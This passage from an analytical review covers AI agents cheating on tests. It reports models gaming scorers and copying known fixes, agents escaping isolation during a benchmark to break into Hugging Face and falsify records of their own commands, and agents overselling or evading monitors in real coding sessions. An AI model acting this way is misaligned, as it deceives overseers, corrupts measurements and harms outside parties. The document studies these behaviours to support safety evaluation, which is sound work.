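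Warnings worked best before the check had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent warned the team chat about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% cheated if it was marked as accepted. In another experiment without labels, one cheater in a record of six teammates led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

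The effect varied greatly between models and problems. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About 16,000 of the 20,111 agents were GPT-5.6-luna. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents gave no warnings. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

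### How closely the experiments resemble deployed teams

Both studies put agents in situations where they couldn't fully succeed, which makes a bad choice easy to detect but also more likely than in ordinary work. In Vaid's experiments, the automatic check accepted only cheats, so the record contained no honest work that had passed. In a typical software project, most correct code passes the tests, so an agent would see many examples of honest work passing. However, impossible tests do occur in practice, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified, and agents often work from shared code and test results.

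Srinivasan and colleagues' basic team was also unusually divided. Nine agents split the work of writing a program that one agent could write, and the coders could not message one another. A company would probably test the finished product before using it on patients, and might assign someone to do so from the start. But the team with a group chat and the teams with reviewers are more like real arrangements, and they did not reliably match the single agent.

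The percentages therefore show that behaviour can change a great deal with the way a team divides its work and shares results, even when the model stays the same, but they don't estimate how often deployed teams cheat or neglect safety. Developers who test a model only on its own would miss these changes in behaviour.

### What independence requires

A second checker adds most when it catches errors that the first one misses. The formula for effective votes gives 2 for two uncorrelated judges and 2.2 for Kohli's panel of nine. Reducing the panel's average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise its effective votes to 3.5, more than any number of additional judges could achieve at the original correlation.

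Training judges differently is one way to make their errors less correlated, but choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee this. The judges in Kohli's panel came from seven developers and still made many of the same mistakes, possibly because their training data and methods overlap. Training one judge specifically to find the errors that another misses might work better than using two general-purpose models.

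Checkers can also use different evidence. A reviewer that runs the finished sepsis program on patient records can see how many patients it misses, which a reviewer that reads only one part of the program can't. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. An agent that doesn't know the test inputs can't write code specifically for them, although hidden tests can still contain mistakes.

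Combining different checking methods helps because they tend to fail for different reasons. A confident explanation has no effect on a program that recalculates a result, and a judge that reads the explanation may notice that the program calculated the wrong quantity. But if both work from the same ambiguous specification, they may misread it in the same way, as many of the coding agents did in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment.

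A person can ask what the specification was meant to achieve, and may know things that neither the agent nor an AI judge has seen. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice the figure for the nine AI judges. That comparison favours people, because the annotators' majority defined the correct answers, so a mistake that most of them shared would not be counted. Knight and Leveson's students also shared errors, although they worked separately. People are most useful as an additional check if they examine the work itself and have the authority to stop or change it, like the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams.

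Developers can measure how much a second checker adds by giving it known errors that the first checker accepted. If the second checker normally catches 90% of errors but only 20% of these, the pair will miss 80% of the errors that the first checker missed. The test should use outputs from the agent they will check, because optimisation against the first checker changes which errors that checker accepts.

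## Cheating in evaluations of frontier agents, 2025–2026

Many of the agents described so far cheated because a researcher had told them to, planted a loophole or set a test they could not pass honestly. Since 2025, evaluators have also caught leading models cheating on tests that were meant only to measure their abilities.

METR described several cases of cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of its runs on a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR thought this was probably because the agent can see the code that scores it on RE-Bench. In one task, the agent had to make a program run faster, but o3 found and returned the correct answer that the scoring code had already calculated. METR also found that telling the model not to cheat made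 little difference.

Other researchers also found that o3 cheated. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes ten new runs of o3 on the RE-Bench task of speeding up a fine-tuning script. An AI judge classed all ten as cheating. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compares five models in four scenarios and reports that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

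### A measurement that cheating spoiled

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. When METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted cheating attempts.

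| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three treatments is satisfactory. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It instead based its judgement about risk on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, from which it concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

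### Looking up known fixes

Evaluators can learn more about a model's real ability by removing the shortcut and repeating the test. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did this with two benchmarks of real software bugs. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an auditing agent read 731 attempts on SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor did not know which attempts had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts. In 57% of all attempts, the model found the merged change or the corrected file on the public web, and in 9% it extracted the fix from the project's history.

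Cursor then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If 63% of its original successes were copied, those successes made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points. Opus 4.8 could therefore probably have fixed the bug itself on roughly three-quarters of the tasks where it copied a fix. This estimate is rough because the restrictions also blocked legitimate searches and Jain reports no human check of the auditor's verdicts.

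Copying matters more for comparisons between models. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, with each model at its highest effort setting.

| Model | Standard environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the standard score rose by 14.8 points. The sealed score, measured when the agents had nothing to copy, rose by 6.0 points, a gain about 60% smaller.

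Cursor has a commercial reason to criticise public benchmarks because it promotes its own private one. But its model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, at 20.7 points. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed later changes from the project histories, and Cursor was using older copies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a program to obtain a secret string. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many found a way to communicate through a shared message board, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators,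 attributes roughly 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI and the investigators at first gave different accounts of what the agents wanted. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agents were trying to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could already produce the answer to any task. They inferred from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag and would fail them for cheating. They hoped to learn enough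 about the scorer to deceive it.

OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores. They obtained credentials and some private data from Hugging Face, but METR saw few results that would have helped the agents trick the scorer.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as METR's report, comes closer to METR's view. It still names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, but adds that most agents already had the correct flag and that many carried on because of the supposed check. The two motives may belong to different stages, and Greenblatt lists the search for particular solutions among the agents' less common reasons for joining. OpenAI first described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark, but its later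 account includes agents that drifted from their own tasks to gather access and information for the group. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt, which makes it harder to judge how far the instructions encouraged this persistence.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent can't pass an impossible task honestly, however long it tries, and OpenAI found that agents took more risks as they used more reasoning effort.

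The group also drew in agents that had doubts. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack, including over 90% of those already active on the board when the attack began. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, but ran it after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Cheating also spread through a shared record in Vaid's experiments, but the researcher had supplied that record, whereas these agents built their own.

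Some agents learned to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it analysed, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the cases it noticed were small tests, though it can't rule out that it missed subtler ones. The agents' reasoning in these cases concerned the automated scorer, not human readers. Such falsification goes further than the cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, in which no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

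The investigation covered little outside 7 to 13 July, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside its remit. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

### Overstated success in ordinary work

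Cheating in evaluations may be weak evidence of how agents behave in everyday use, because evaluations are unusual situations. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) examines 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public SWE-chat collection and the rest from Transluce's own work. An AI judge checked the sessions for overselling, which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a check or review without permission. While the researchers were refining the judge's instructions, a second model challenged every case the judge called severe.

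| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, all cases | Transluce, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The definition of overselling is broad. In one mild case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. In a severe case, an agent asked the user sixteen questions through a broken tool, received only empty replies, and recorded invented answers as the user's decisions.

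Neither pair of rates describes coding agents in general. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break. Most of the public sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which is several versions behind the models of late 2026. The difference between the two collections may come from the users, the tasks or the models. Even so, the study shows that agents misreport their work when nobody is testing them. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar pattern "agentic upward deception", by analogy with employees who mislead their superiors.

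In ordinary work, a model may oversell its results without looking for an answer key, or vice versa. MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026) summarises an argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist that a model may cheat adaptively only when it recognises that something is grading it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extract hidden tests in METR's evaluations but did not look for answers in ordinary software work. If the argument is right, a high cheating rate in a test exaggerates the risk that a model will look for answers in deployment. It would also mean that a model could behave well whenever it recognises a test for cheating, so a low rate would be just as hard to interpret.

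### Three ways to measure cheating

Most evaluators find cheating by reading transcripts afterwards, usually with the help of an AI monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for its cybersecurity tests, in which the rules limit what an agent may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. In one test, which a configuration mistake had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, but failed.

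AISI treats its cheating rates as minimums because a monitor can miss cases. It also found two other ways of detecting cheating unreliable. When it asked models about their conduct, they called their cheating wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

A second method is to plant a shortcut and record which agents take it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Software logged every time an agent opened one of these files, so nobody had to interpret a transcript. The researchers ran five models on each task without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. The table gives the share of runs in which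 the agent used the folder.

| Instruction added to the task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid any information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not open solutions or tests | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
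| Do not read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

Instructions made a large difference for four of the models, unlike in METR's experiment with o3. Newer models may follow such instructions better, or leaving a folder closed may be easier than giving up a shortcut on a task that is hard to do honestly. Other evidence suggests that the surrounding text matters. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold, and Jain reports more cheating attempts when Cursor told agents to keep working without stopping. But developers can forbid a particular shortcut only if they know about it, so the general warning in the second row is the most realistic instruction. Even with that warning, every model took the shortcut in at least 11.8% of runs.

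The first row is harder to interpret. The note in the planted folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid opening them, and programmers routinely look through the files they are given. In one run, Claude Opus 5 opened the tests, told the user it had done so and offered to redo the work without them. In the log, that run counts the same as one in which an agent copied the solution and said nothing.

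Different planted or artificial shortcuts also rank models differently. Roth and colleagues tested four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, and all four cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for reward hacking, none cheated on more than 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four on the planted folders and the least on ImpossibleBench. *Steering RL Training* (December 2025) gives one reason to distrust tests that contradict the instructions: a model that obeys the wrong test may be confused about what the user wants. No single benchmark therefore measures a model's general tendency to cheat.

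The third method is to count attempts to cheat in an environment sealed so that they cannot succeed. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models unseen programming problems in an environment that contained no answers. Nearly every model still tried to find one. They searched the project's history, then its underlying storage, and then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or hidden tests. Most attempts were on the hardest problems. Gui considers this searching a habit learned in training environments that leak answers. That is plausible, but an experiment on finished models cannot establish where they learned it.

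Sealing protects the score and lets evaluators measure a model's willingness to look for an answer separately from its chance of finding one. It may inflate the number of attempts, because an agent that finds nothing has a reason to keep looking, and because searching a project's history is often legitimate. Planted shortcuts record one kind of cheating more clearly but miss all others. Reading transcripts can uncover kinds of cheating that nobody foresaw, as it did in METR's evaluations, but the results depend on the monitor.

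### Agents that do not want to cheat

Repairing a benchmark's verifier closes one loophole at a time, and Gui's results suggest that agents will keep searching for the next one. In the Hugging Face incident, the isolated environment was one of the obstacles that agents overcame. Developers also can't isolate agents for most real work, because users want agents that can search the web, read a project's history and use other people's services. An agent that doesn't want to cheat would be safe to use even when its verifier is wrong, and it would report a broken test instead of exploiting it. These are strong reasons to work on agents' motives as well as their tests.

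Evidence also suggests that tolerating small cheats in training can cause larger problems. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be exploited. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims and co-operated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but much of its misconduct in agentic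 tasks remained.

One remedy, known as inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This one-line change to its instructions reduced other misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in over 99% of cases. The researchers' explanation is that a model rewarded for something it understands to be forbidden also learns to break rules more generally. On this account, rewarding cheating that the instructions permit does not teach the model to break rules.

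Inoculation limits what else a model learns from cheating, but it doesn't teach the model to be honest about its work, and the faulty reward still favours the cheat over the skill that developers wanted to teach. The experiment also described the cheats to the model in advance, so it doesn't show how often misconduct would spread from cheats that a model discovers by itself. Permission to cheat helps when the shortcut is faking a test result, but it might be dangerous if the available shortcuts include attacking another company's systems.

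Later incidents make the spread of misconduct a concern outside the laboratory too. After breaches involving its Claude models, Anthropic studied a model trained on 80 environments that reward cheating. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded extensive experience in such environments can teach models to carry out long sequences of harmful actions. OpenAI found that its agents increasingly probed their environment and communicated without permission during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. It says training then reinforced some of this probing.

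OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses a fault in the usual reward, which scores an honest report that a task is impossible the same as any other failure. But another verifier still has to judge whether the agent stopped for a good reason, and an agent might learn to declare difficult tasks broken, or to cheat only where that verifier won't detect it.

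METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look better. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection.

### What a low cheating rate means

Cheating rates are already very low on some tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks in Thaman's benchmark, and none of the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on EvilGenie cheated more than 2% of the time.

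A low cheating rate could mean that training has made a model more honest, or that the model has learned to recognise tests for cheating. Developers train on tasks much like those evaluators use, and a single benchmark covers few of the situations an agent will meet.

A low cheating rate may also mean that the test offers few opportunities to cheat. The four models that hardly cheated on EvilGenie cheated on most of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, and a scenario with one obvious shortcut doesn't test what an agent would do with a week, internet access and an impossible task. A capable model may also cheat less because it can do the work honestly. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators would need new kinds of scenario, tasks beyond the model's ability, and records of ordinary use in which the model has no sign that anyone is grading it. Low cheating rates in all three would be good evidence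 of honesty.

### Whether abler models cheat more

Cursor's results suggest that newer models gain more from copying, at least within one family. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain rose from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 9.1 for Opus 4.8, both at the highest effort setting. But it didn't rise between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The gain also varied with effort. Opus 4.8 gained 3.8 to 5.2 points at its three lower settings and more than 8 at its two highest.

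AISI found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating across developers, and attributes the differences largely to how each company trains its models. Roth and colleagues also found large differences between developers' models. With the general warning, agents took the planted shortcut in between 11.8% (Kimi K3) and 59.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of runs. In Transluce's public sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 oversold its work in 54.5% of cases and the newer Opus 4.7 in 17.4%. However, people used the two models for different tasks, and only 46 sessions used Opus 4.7.

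Greater ability probably helps a model find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss, but it also reduces the number of tasks on which the model needs one. Roth and colleagues, like Gui, found more cheating on harder tasks, so a model that looks honest on today's benchmark may cheat when evaluators replace that benchmark with a harder one. The rate of cheating also doesn't measure the damage. As AISI points out, more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more harm, even if they cheat no more often. In 2025, o3 copied an answer from the scoring code of its own test. A year later, several hundred agents broke into another company to find out how their own test worked.
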